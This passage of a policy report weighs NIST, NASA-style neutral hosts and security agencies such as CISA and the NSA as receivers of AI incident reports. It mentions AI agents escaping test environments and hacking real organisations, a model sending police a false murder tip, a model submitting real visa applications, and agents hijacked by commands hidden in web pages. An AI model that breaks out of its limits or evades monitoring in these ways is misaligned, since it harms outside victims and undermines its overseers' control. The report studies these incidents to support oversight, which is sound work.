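Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act in 2002, after the collapse of the World Trade Center. It allows NIST to send a team of experts when a building failure has killed many people or could have done so. The team can enter the site, inspect records, and take and test materials. NIST's director can issue subpoenas for witnesses and documents. The team's job is to find the likely technical cause, assess the evacuation and emergency response, and recommend changes to building standards. The team does not decide who was at fault, and NIST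 cannot force anyone to adopt the recommendations.

The investigation of the Station nightclub fire shows how this works. In February 2003, a band's pyrotechnics set fire to foam on the walls of the club in West Warwick, Rhode Island, and 100 people died. NIST studied video from inside the building, ran computer simulations and built a full-scale model of part of the club, which it burned with and without sprinklers. Conditions became deadly in about a minute and a half without sprinklers, but people could have survived for much longer with them. NIST published its findings in 2005 and recommended sprinklers in all new nightclubs and in many existing ones.

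An AI investigator would need several of the same skills, including preserving evidence, reconstructing an event and testing whether a particular safeguard would have prevented it. But NIST would have to work much faster than it did in Rhode Island, because two years after an AI incident the developer may well have retired the model involved.

The law also offers only limited protection to people who volunteer information. It bars NIST from disclosing volunteered safety information that is not directly related to the failure under investigation, if disclosure would discourage others from providing it. A company's account of its own AI incident would be directly related almost by definition, so the same wording in an AI law would not protect it. Exemptions for trade secrets could still cover parts of the report.

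A separate provision bars the parties in a lawsuit for damages from using NIST's investigation report as evidence, which is closer to what a company's lawyers would want. Plaintiffs can still try to obtain the underlying documents from the company. Congress has already given NIST the power to compel evidence without making it a regulator, and has limited how others may use the results. But none of these powers extends to AI systems, and a hub that used subpoenas to obtain reports would no longer be voluntary.

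### What NIST's AI centre could contribute

CAISI, unlike the NVD team, has experience handling AI companies' secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, which it has since renegotiated, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and it can test models in classified settings.

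Companies give CAISI valuable and potentially dangerous technology to test, which is better evidence of trust than a trade association's praise. But it is only indirect evidence that they would report failures. A company chooses which model to submit and may gain from learning its weaknesses before release, whereas an incident report concerns something that has already gone wrong and could lead to a lawsuit. Experts from other agencies may also take part in CAISI's evaluations, so a company would want to know which of them could see its incident reports.

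CAISSI is also small. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calculates that a loan from a government technology fund raised the centre's operating budget to about $15 million. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at around $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, even if the centre spent nothing on computing.

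IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. With $26 million, it could run basic evaluations but would lack the capacity to work AI incident response into industry standards. In budget slides from June, NIST (2026) planned to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, which is close to the lower figure. The request for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole fell from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

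Congress might provide more. H.R. 9363, a bill to establish the centre in law, would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say what the centre would need. Money may not be enough on its own. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same July hearing that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

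The centre's independence is another difficulty. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its director lost the job in April within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned a few months later. Two anonymous former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money.

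A developer that told CAISI about a failure might reasonably assume that the White House would soon hear of it too, which would be a serious problem for a body that receives confidential reports. And if the centre does not publish what it learns, other developers and the public cannot benefit from the reports.

### Guidance for companies, but no system for receiving reports

NIST's recent work on AI incidents has mostly been about how companies should respond when something goes wrong internally. It continues a tradition of incident response guidance that *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces back to 1991. The current version of that guidance, published in 2025, is for organisations' own response teams, and the October 2026 guidance on control incidents explicitly builds on it.

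On May 14, 2026, NIST held a workshop on extending this guidance to AI, with more than 400 participants, including people from government, industry and universities. Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing AI incidents into attacks on an AI system, such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data, and harm caused by the system's misuse or malfunction. NIST planned to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI systems and write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

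Both categories have gaps that would matter to a host. The second's working definition requires harm, so it would exclude a malfunction that hurt nobody. The first includes attacks that pose an imminent danger, but the Philadelphia tip and the visa applications involved no attacker, so neither category clearly covers them.

Another set of workshop slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes sharing information from reporting incidents. Developers, researchers and governments continuously share safety information to learn from each other. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated government body. NIST's workshop brought people together to share information, but it was not set up for incident reporting.

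NIST published the workshop's findings in November as Internal Report 8621. Besides updating its guidance, NIST identified future work on monitoring, collecting evidence, and clarifying how responsibilities are divided among developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users. This work would improve incident reports, since a developer that keeps good logs can tell a host much more than one that doesn't, but it would not provide a place to send the reports.

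### What would transfer and what would be new

NIST could probably produce a good reporting form and a shared set of categories sooner than most agencies. Its staff have maintained common formats for software flaws for two decades, and they have already gathered many of the people who would need to agree on one for AI. Unlike most other hosts, CAISI could also try to reproduce a failure instead of relying on the company's description, because developers already give its evaluators access to their models. The fire investigators did something similar when they rebuilt part of the nightclub.

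Confidential intake would be almost entirely new to NIST and would require a new organisation within the agency, rather than an extra task for an existing team. NIST would need staff who could win engineers' trust, ask follow-up questions and remove identifying details without making the reports useless. It would also need a law that protected the reports themselves, since the protections in the building safety law would not cover them. Croxton and colleagues proposed $10–25 million a year for the hub, which is more than the NVD's entire 2023 funding of about $7.5 million and at least as much as CAISSI's annual appropriation.

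Congress could divide AI incident reporting between NIST and another body, much as the work of cataloguing software flaws is already divided. CISA sponsors the programme that numbers the flaws, MITRE maintains it and NIST analyses the entries. For AI, NIST could define the categories and help to test models, while the other body received the reports and protected the people who wrote them. The agencies would have to agree at the outset who does what, or they could duplicate each other's work, as NIST and CISA did.

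## The case for a neutral operator outside the regulator

If NIST defined the categories, a separate body with no stake in the reports' contents could receive them. Supporters of a neutral operator want a host that cannot punish the people who report to it or profit from what they disclose. A regulator does not qualify because it can punish them. An association of AI companies cannot fine anyone, but its members could use a competitor's reported incidents to win customers. NIST qualifies as long as it cannot impose penalties.

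The usual model for a neutral operator is ASRS, the aviation reporting system that NASA runs for the FAA. Wei and Heim describe it as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. NASA also runs a railway version, which has been much less successful, so comparing them gives a rough test of how much neutrality achieves by itself.

### Why the FAA gave the job to NASA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA (2026).

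The FAA set up a reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots who used it would be admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, and the FAA recognised that this "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no enforcement role, to design and run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA began taking reports on April 15, 1976. The FAA still pays for ASRS and grants the immunity that encourages people to use it.

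### From the form to the alert

Anyone can file a report, online or by post, although most come from people who work in aviation. The top of the form is an identification strip with the author's name and address. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, so they can usually tell an ordinary slip from a new hazard.
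2. They merge reports about the same event and choose which ones need detailed analysis.
3. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the author.
4. Staff remove the identifying details and return the strip to the author, stamped with the date, as proof of filing.
5. They add the finished record to a public database and destroy the original report.

After the last step, NASA has no name to give the FAA or a court. It also cannot contact the author if a similar report arrives a year later. The database had about 220,500 records in September 2022, roughly one for every nine reports received by then. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the reports are unverified, so the records can show that a problem exists but are a poor guide to how common it is.

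Analysts can send a warning before they finish the full analysis. When a report describes a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, they send a de-identified warning to whoever could fix it. Urgent warnings go out as Alert Bulletins and others as For Your Information notices, and NASA discusses some of them in a monthly call with the FAA. NASA cannot order anyone to act. In 2023, it sent a notice about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge so that nobody would mistake the area for one in use.

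### What the author gets in return

A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA can still receive a formal finding of violation from the FAA. But the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement case during the previous five years.
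- The pilot can prove that they filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip supplies the proof. This immunity comes on top of the rule that keeps most reports out of enforcement.

Confidentiality has exceptions too. Under an earlier version of the programme's rules (FAA, 2011), NASA sent reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It also sent both to the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. ASRS is therefore a system for near misses, hazards and minor violations, and it supplements the system for investigating crashes.

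The immunity is valuable to pilots partly because the FAA might find out about a violation anyway. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has to assume a controller noticed, and filling in a form is an easy way to protect a licence. Many AI failures have no outside witness, so an engineer or company would gain less from the same offer.

### Fifty years of reports

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. The totals include reports that airlines' own safety programmes pass on. In February 2026, a slightly quieter month than usual, NASA received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts.

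NASA credits ASRS with contributing to the development of collision-avoidance systems and to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. This is NASA's own account of a program it runs, and it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

The system seems cheap for its size. HigherGov, a website that tracks government contracts, lists a forecast of $20.1–50 million for the next contract to run ASRS and related systems, due for award in 2029. If that contract lasts just over five years, like the current one, it will cost about $4–10 million a year, or very roughly $30–80 per report at the present volume. These figures exclude NASA's spending on its own staff. Croxton and colleagues' estimate of $10–25 million a year for an AI hub looks high by comparison, but ASRS has had half a century to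 become efficient, and its analysts read most reports only briefly.

### The railway copy

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates US railways, started the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) as a pilot in 2007 and modelled it on ASRS. NASA took over as host around 2010. On its C3RS website, NASA describes itself as an "honest broker" because it has no regulatory interest in the railways.

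A train driver who misses a temporary speed restriction, for example, can send NASA a report, usually within three working days. Analysts with at least ten years' experience in the industry screen it, call the driver if they need more detail and remove anything that would identify the driver. They then send it to a peer review team at the driver's own railroad, made up of managers, union representatives and FRA inspectors. The team looks for the cause and recommends a remedy, and the railroad decides whether to pay for it.

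*Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that only 23 of nearly 800 railroads were taking part in C3RS as of August 2022, though they employed about 23 per cent of eligible workers. None of the seven largest freight railroads, which employ most of the workforce, belonged. Two of them, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, had joined the pilot and left. Former participants complained that close calls did not seem to be falling and that C3RS duplicated a railroad's own reporting system.

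Some reports also contained too little detail to be useful. One peer review team received a report that said only "I was speeding". NASA told the auditors that 73 per cent of reports in the previous year had needed a follow-up call and that 60 per cent of those calls had succeeded, so nearly three in ten reports needed clarification that NASA never got. Some workers did not answer because they did not recognise the number, and others worried about confidentiality. One passenger railroad had received only five reports in about three years, too few to reveal any pattern.

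Seven of the eight participating railroads that GAO interviewed said C3RS had alerted them to safety problems they hadn't known about. Managers at one freight railroad learned that crews were breaking a temporary speed restriction and took steps to stop it.

Participation has grown since then. An advisory committee approved a nationwide expansion in late 2022. After a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, all seven large freight railroads pledged to join, according to FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*. But Norfolk Southern's first agreement, which the FRA announced in January 2024, was only a pilot for members of two unions at three sites. NASA has now received more than 30,000 railway reports in all, about as many as ASRS receives in three months.

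### What differed when the host was the same

NASA hosted both systems with much the same procedures, and both the FRA and NASA say C3RS has never had a known breach of confidentiality. The difference in participation must therefore come mostly from something other than the host's neutrality.

The most obvious difference is that pilots can report to ASRS without anyone's agreement, while railway workers are protected from discipline only after their employer, their union (if they have one) and the FRA sign an agreement. They negotiate this agreement separately for each railroad, so an employer can keep its whole workforce out of the scheme by refusing to sign.

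Employers had reason to do so, because a railroad that joins C3RS has to promise not to discipline workers for mistakes they report, whereas the FAA chose to waive its own penalties for pilots. Managers at six of the 14 non-participating railroads in GAO's sample disliked this, and half of those feared that workers would report incidents just to escape punishment. According to Fortune (2024), the railroads' trade association has pushed for an exception for repeat violations within five years, which it says exists in aviation. If it means ASRS, the comparison is loose, because that system's five-year condition depends on an earlier FAA finding of violation, not on whether someone has filed a report before.

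Workers told their unions they were reluctant to use railroads' own safety hotlines for fear of retribution. Ten of the 14 railroads cited those internal systems as a reason they didn't need C3RS. The workers' fear is a good argument for a neutral host, but under C3RS the employer decides whether workers can use one.

Railroad managers used to their own hotlines also found the system slow. To protect a report's author, NASA waits at least 30 days, and may wait up to 90, before sending the report to the peer review team, though it can warn a railroad about an urgent hazard within days. ASRS faces less pressure to be fast because it does not return each report to the author's employer for action.

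C3RS was also less visible to outsiders, so railroads that had not joined had little chance to see its benefits. NASA has published a monthly aviation newsletter since 1979, but most of its railway newsletters were not on either agency's website when GAO checked. The public could not search the railway reports until 2021.

Airlines also run voluntary programmes that depend on agreements with the FAA and unions, and they share the reports with ASRS, so the employer's veto is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, told GAO that the FRA should create "more enticing incentives" for railroads, as the FAA had done for airlines. Company agreements can apparently work when the regulator makes them attractive enough. Two industries are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most.

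### Whether AI would look more like aviation or rail

AI in the United States is closer to rail in one important respect. AI engineers do not need a federal licence, so no regulator can encourage them to report by promising not to act against it. They are more likely to fear their employer, and the employer is more likely to fear lawsuits and enforcement by several agencies. A neutral host cannot remove any of these threats. Congress would have to protect employees who report without permission, as Croxton and colleagues proposed for their hub, and limit how other agencies could use the reports.

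Wei and Heim also expect competition to discourage AI developers from sharing information through a system like ASRS, since companies have been reluctant to reveal details of their models and training data. But airlines compete too, and United kept its warning about the approach to Dulles inside the company. ASRS avoided this problem by asking individuals, rather than airlines, to report. An AI engineer could likewise describe a failure without revealing how the company trained the model, though the engineer may have no right to hand over the logs the host would need.

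The NTSB, which has no power to regulate, gives outside experts and interested parties another reason to cooperate by letting them take part in its investigations and see what the investigators learn. An AI host could make the same offer after a serious incident, but confidentiality would be harder to maintain because the participants would know whose system had failed.

These systems may also be hard to copy because unions, which help run some of the FAA's voluntary programmes, barely exist in AI companies. This is a bigger obstacle for C3RS than for ASRS, since a pilot needs no union agreement to report to ASRS. But unions supported ASRS from its early days, and the host of an AI reporting system would have to win engineers' trust without that help.

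AI also causes harm in many different sectors. A retired airline captain can understand most reports about airliners, but no single expert could assess a false police tip, a biased hiring tool and a medical error. The host could pass reports to specialists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing regulators could address many of the risks that reports uncover, perhaps without new powers specific to AI. But because regulators can punish, a neutral host would have to de-identify reports before forwarding them, which would make it harder for regulators to act on particular cases.

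Wei and Heim also worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The FAA's voluntary programmes depend on a close relationship with airlines, and a similar relationship with AI companies might look like favouritism. Sending reports to a separate host reduces this danger because it has no rules to relax. The host would still depend on the industry's goodwill for reports, and might hesitate to issue an alert that embarrassed a major contributor.

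De-identification may be the hardest part to copy. One small freight railroad told GAO that it had too few employees and incidents to keep the identities of people who filed reports secret. The small number of leading AI developers poses a similar problem. If a host had warned in August 2026 that a model practising on live web pages had sent a false murder tip to the police, rivals could have narrowed the source to a few developers. A vaguer alert, advising developers to check whether their test agents can submit web forms, would have revealed much less and still been useful.

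### Who could be the neutral host for AI

No existing body combines NASA's independence with good access to AI companies' private information.

| Possible host | Independence | Access to non-public facts | Legal protection | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | No power over AI companies, but part of the executive branch | Whatever reporters volunteer | Its aviation and rail protections do not cover AI | Another agency would have to pay |
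| Federally funded research centre | Not a regulator, but depends on government sponsors | Possible through agreements with developers | Would need contracts or a new law | Government contract |
| Charity similar to the UK's CHIRP | Outside government and industry, if its donors are too | Whatever reporters volunteer | Would need a new law | Donations or grants |
| Existing public databases | Mostly separate from developers | Very little | Not designed for confidential reports | Depends on their parent organisations |
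| Industry body | Controlled by the companies that would report | Potentially good among members | Contracts between members | Members' fees |

NASA had to learn an unfamiliar field to run C3RS, so it recruited railway experts and built a classification with about 2,000 codes. It could presumably do the same for AI, with another agency reimbursing it as the FRA does for C3RS. ASRS's low cost per report would probably not carry over, because AI specialists would cost more and tracing what an agent did through a long log would take longer than reading a pilot's account of a missed altitude. AI engineers, unlike pilots, also have no experience of trusting NASA with their mistakes.

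Non-profits and universities run federally funded research centres for the government under long-term contracts. The MITRE Corporation operates several, and Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute. Both know far more about software than NASA's aviation analysts do, and MITRE already maintains the list of software flaws that feeds NIST's database. But these centres depend on their sponsors. An AI company might hesitate to confide in a centre whose main customer was a security agency, and a lapsed contract could halt the work, as it did at NIST in 2024.

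CHIRP, which NASA lists as the British counterpart of ASRS, dates from 1982. A charity like CHIRP might appeal to an engineer who distrusted both the government and their employer. It could routinely delete names from reports after following up, as NASA does, which would give the people who reported some protection even without a special law. But it could not offer immunity unless regulators agreed to honour its promises, and a large donation from an AI company would weaken its claim to be neutral.

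The AI Incident Database, AIAAIC (a similar repository) and the OECD's monitor, which searches news reports for incidents, are good at recording what the public already knows. Wei and Heim argue that such databases need support from both companies and governments to contribute much more. An independent database can win that support, as the National Performance of Dams Program has. It has assembled material from federal agencies, engineers, professional bodies and private collections, and dam safety engineers from government and industry helped write its guidelines for reporting incidents. An AI database would also need a separate confidential channel before it could do ASRS's job.

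Industry bodies have the opposite problem. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, could exchange technical details quickly and under contract, as could members of an AI information-sharing centre like those that other industries use for cyber threats. But a company's reports would go to its competitors, and an employee who wanted to bypass their employer would be reporting to a body that the employer helped to fund. Such a group would be better suited to receiving de-identified alerts from a neutral host, because its members could act on them without knowing who sent the original report.

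## The case for security agencies as host

Supporters of a security agency as host want reports of ongoing incidents to go to people who can act on them the same day. An AI agent that has broken into another company's network may still be there, and someone may need to shut it down, warn the victim and find out where it sent any data it took. If an outsider has stolen a model's weights, the thief can copy them within hours. NASA's analysts read an aviation report within five working days, which is soon enough to learn from a mistake that is already over but could be too slow for these incidents.

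They also argue that a useful report of a serious failure might explain how to get past a model's safeguards or describe a weakness that its owner has not yet fixed. Security agencies have classified networks and staff with clearances, and they are used to keeping such details from attackers. They may also know things that no other host could find out. The NSA, which collects foreign signals intelligence, might be able to tell a company that another government was already exploiting the weakness the company had just reported.

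This case is stronger now than it was in 2024, when Croxton and colleagues passed over CISA, because some AI incidents are now computer intrusions, which CISA and the NSA deal with all the time. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped from test environments that summer and hacked real organisations or websites. In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

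But a round-the-clock response team can do little about an intrusion until someone reports it. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), AI companies often disclosed these breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

### The demand for immediate disclosure

The White House has put security officials in charge of the problem. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), is one of its vice-chairs. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

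The warning has no legal force of its own. The Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). AI chief executives signed an accord with President Trump in September, but he described it as "morally binding". The White House said the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15.

A company that ignored the demand could still get into trouble, because another of the Force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. His role also gives a company's lawyers a reason to be careful about what they disclose.

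At the October meeting, the Force assigned Michael to design a process for AI companies to report incidents. The process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. To work, it will have to define what counts as an incident and whether "immediately" means from the event or from its discovery. For the false police tip in Philadelphia, the event and its discovery were 72 days apart.

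On November 12, Michael told the Force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. By early December, the administration had not announced a form, a deadline or an office to receive the reports. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the October meeting started a 120-day window for the Force's work, which would end around February 12, 2027.

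The administration has moved from warnings towards incentives. Participants in the November meeting also discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, describes the proposed protection as covering AI companies. Reuters, which cited an administration spokesperson, mentioned only infrastructure providers, and its account is more reliable.

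A White House memo followed in December. According to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), it gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage companies to report cyber threats voluntarily, and it eases the companies' liability. A memo can limit enforcement by federal agencies, but it cannot stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing. Even so, officials seem to have concluded that companies won't report candidly if they expect to be punished for it.

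### What counts as a control incident

The day after the Force's first formal meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published their *Key Practices*, which contain the most precise federal definitions so far. The administration calls advanced AI "super intelligence", so the full term is "SI control incident". To qualify, an agent's action must be significant and uninstructed, and it must compromise either an explicit or implied limit that the operator set on the task or a measure meant to keep humans in control.

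If an attacker hijacks an agent by hiding commands in a web page, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. The attack is a security problem, but they would not class it as primarily a control incident. Michael's process is supposed to cover jailbreaks as well, so the two schemes differ in scope.

The definition does not require harm, hacking, or any effect outside the company. An agent that made an unauthorised payment or moved machinery without permission could qualify. The agencies have not yet worked out how to score severity, so each company has to decide what "significant" means.

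A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, staff might discover that a supposedly sealed test environment was connected to the internet before any agent used the connection.

This use of "near miss" differs from that in older industries, where the term depends on whether anyone was harmed. Anthropic's visa applications look like near misses in the older sense, but Hoefer thinks they closely resemble a control incident, since the model was supposed to use a practice form and went to the real one. The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify because its classification depends on what limits Anthropic's instructions implied.

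The agencies have not described the term "control incident" consistently. In its press release about the guidance, the NSA (2026) wrote that control incidents involve actions "with real-world impacts". A company that relied on that description might not report an agent that broke out of its test environment but was caught before it reached anyone else's systems, even though this could be a control incident under the full definition.

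Under the last three of the ten practices, which cover reporting, a company should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government through NIST, the NSA and CISA, and share information publicly. Each audience needs different information. The Philadelphia police needed to know that the tip was false, the government needs to know whether other companies' agents are doing the same thing, and other developers need to know how to prevent it. Their interests can also conflict, since publishing early helps other developers but could expose a weakness that the affected organisation has not yet fixed.

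### What CISA brings

CISA already does much of what a host for security incident reports would need to do. People can report cyber incidents and upload malicious software through its online portal. CISA uses the material to analyse threats, issue warnings and develop remedies. The form asks for the reporter's name, email address and organisation, which lets staff follow up but makes it unsuitable for an engineer who wants to stay anonymous.

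CISA revised its incident form in November 2026. According to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026), the changes should cut duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first. Being able to link attacks would be useful for AI incidents, because one agent may enter several organisations' systems and each victim sees only its own intrusion.

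The new form also draws on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The catalogue would help describe how an agent got into a network. To explain why the agent did so, CISA would also have to ask about the agent's instructions and permissions, and why the developer's monitoring failed to stop it.

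CISA can learn of some incidents without the AI company's help. Federal law requires civilian agencies to notify it of security incidents involving their systems, and CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* define incidents to include violations of law or of acceptable use policies. The State Department said the visa applications never compromised its systems, but White House officials called the use fraudulent, so the department arguably had an incident to report. CISA would learn of an incident this way only if the affected agency noticed it.

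After years in which the government relied on voluntary cooperation, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 so that CISA would hear from private companies too. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to concerns raised by two major attacks. Hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, and ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline. CIRCIA will require infrastructure operators to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

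Nobody has to meet those deadlines yet, because the law needs a detailed rule to take effect. CISA missed the date Congress set for the rule, and a shutdown of its parent department delayed it further. In July 2026 CISA expected to finish by September, but on November 10 the rule was still awaiting White House review. The delay supports the argument that voluntary schemes are quicker to start. By comparison, NASA's voluntary scheme was accepting aviation reports within a year of the FAA's first attempt at a reporting programme.

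CIRCIA would also miss many AI incidents even if it were in force, because it requires reports only from the infrastructure operator that suffers the attack. If an AI agent broke into a power company's network, the power company might have to report it, but the agent's developer generally would not. The power company might not know that an AI agent was responsible.

A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, supports the voluntary exchange of digital threat information. It protects companies that monitor networks defensively from wiretapping and surveillance rules they might otherwise break. In *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, Constantin (2026) expects company lawyers to gain a veto over sharing if the law expires as scheduled in December 2026. It already lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025. On December 8, Geller (2026) still described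 expiry as a possibility in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*.

Renewing the law would not give an AI host all the protection it needs. The law is about digital threats, so it fits a report of how an agent got through a company's defences better than an account of why engineers let a model practise on live government websites. Companies are likely to be more nervous about sharing the second, because it concerns their own mistakes.

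### What a security host could miss or keep secret

Croxton and colleagues' main objection to CISA was that its expertise is too narrow, and the NSA's press release gives this some support. The release's examples of control incidents are unauthorised network activity, data theft and compromised computer systems. A biased hiring tool or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice would fall well outside that list. A control incident by definition has no attacker, but analysts used to hunting for attackers may still look for one.

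Supporters can reply that a security agency need not receive every report. The events that require action within hours are often intrusions and thefts, which these agencies understand, and other bodies could handle the rest. This is persuasive if someone can tell early which type of event has occurred. A strange payment by an AI agent, for example, might be a coding error, a control incident or the work of a criminal.

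Secrecy is a more serious problem. NASA publishes much of what it learns from aviation reports, but if a security agency classified an AI incident report, few people at other developers could read it, and academic researchers and the public would probably learn nothing. The tenth practice, sharing information publicly, is meant to prevent this, but it is a request to companies and does not commit the agencies to publish.

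The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It defends American systems but gathers intelligence from foreign ones, and an unfixed flaw can help it do so. After the WannaCry attack hit hospitals and businesses in 2017, Microsoft said that the attackers had used an exploit stolen from the NSA. The agency had kept the underlying Windows flaw secret for its own use. An AI company that reported a new way to defeat its model's safeguards might reasonably wonder whether the NSA would want the weakness fixed everywhere.

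Some secrecy is necessary until a weakness is fixed. Congress could limit it by requiring the host to publish a de-identified summary once the affected companies have fixed the problem, or after a set period. Having NIST among the recipients may also help, since most of its work is public. But neither arrangement would reassure an engineer who does not want to report to an intelligence agency, or a foreign developer whose government might object.

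The third difficulty is capacity. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, when the administration cut jobs across the government. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA also had no visible part in the Super Intelligence Force. It did, however, help write the guidance that appeared 11 days later. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, testimony to two House subcommittees, Leiserson (2026) urged Congress to strengthen the country's institutions against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

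Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer of 2026. They are speculating about what monitoring missed, but if they are roughly right, a host that asked for every control incident and near miss could receive far more reports than it could investigate.

CISA is still much larger than NIST's AI centre and has been planning for emergencies. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes new guidance for CISA staff on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond. CISA is therefore better placed than NIST to handle a few urgent cases, but it is less clear that it could also search thousands of minor reports for patterns.

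### One desk for many agencies

The existing cyber reporting system is already confusing, and adding AI reports could make it worse. Wei and Heim count 45 cyber reporting requirements at 22 federal agencies, and several can apply to the same event. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a utility may owe reports on a single incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

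The main federal routes for reporting AI and cyber incidents already differ in who reports, what they report and whether they have to.

| Route | Who reports | What they report | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | None of its own |
| *Key Practices* | Mainly organisations that train or test advanced agents | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary |
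| CISA's portal | Anyone | Cyber incidents and malicious software | Voluntary for most users |
| Federal information security law | Civilian agencies | Incidents involving their own systems | Mandatory |
| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure operators | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | Mandatory once the rule takes effect |

Suppose an agent escaped from a test and entered a power company's network. Once CIRCIA was in force, the power company might have to tell CISA as well as its own regulators. The guidance would ask the developer to tell NIST, the NSA and CISA, and Michael's process might add another office. California's emergency office could also require a report. Engineers would be filling in forms while still trying to contain the agent. Each agency might assume that another was handling the incident, or they might duplicate each other's work, as NIST and CISA did with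 software flaws.

*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers should start by tying each reporting requirement to a public purpose. For AI incidents, emergency responders need a short notice within hours, while learning from the incident requires a fuller account that can wait until the company has investigated. An agency that cannot say which purpose its reporting form serves has a weak case for keeping the form.

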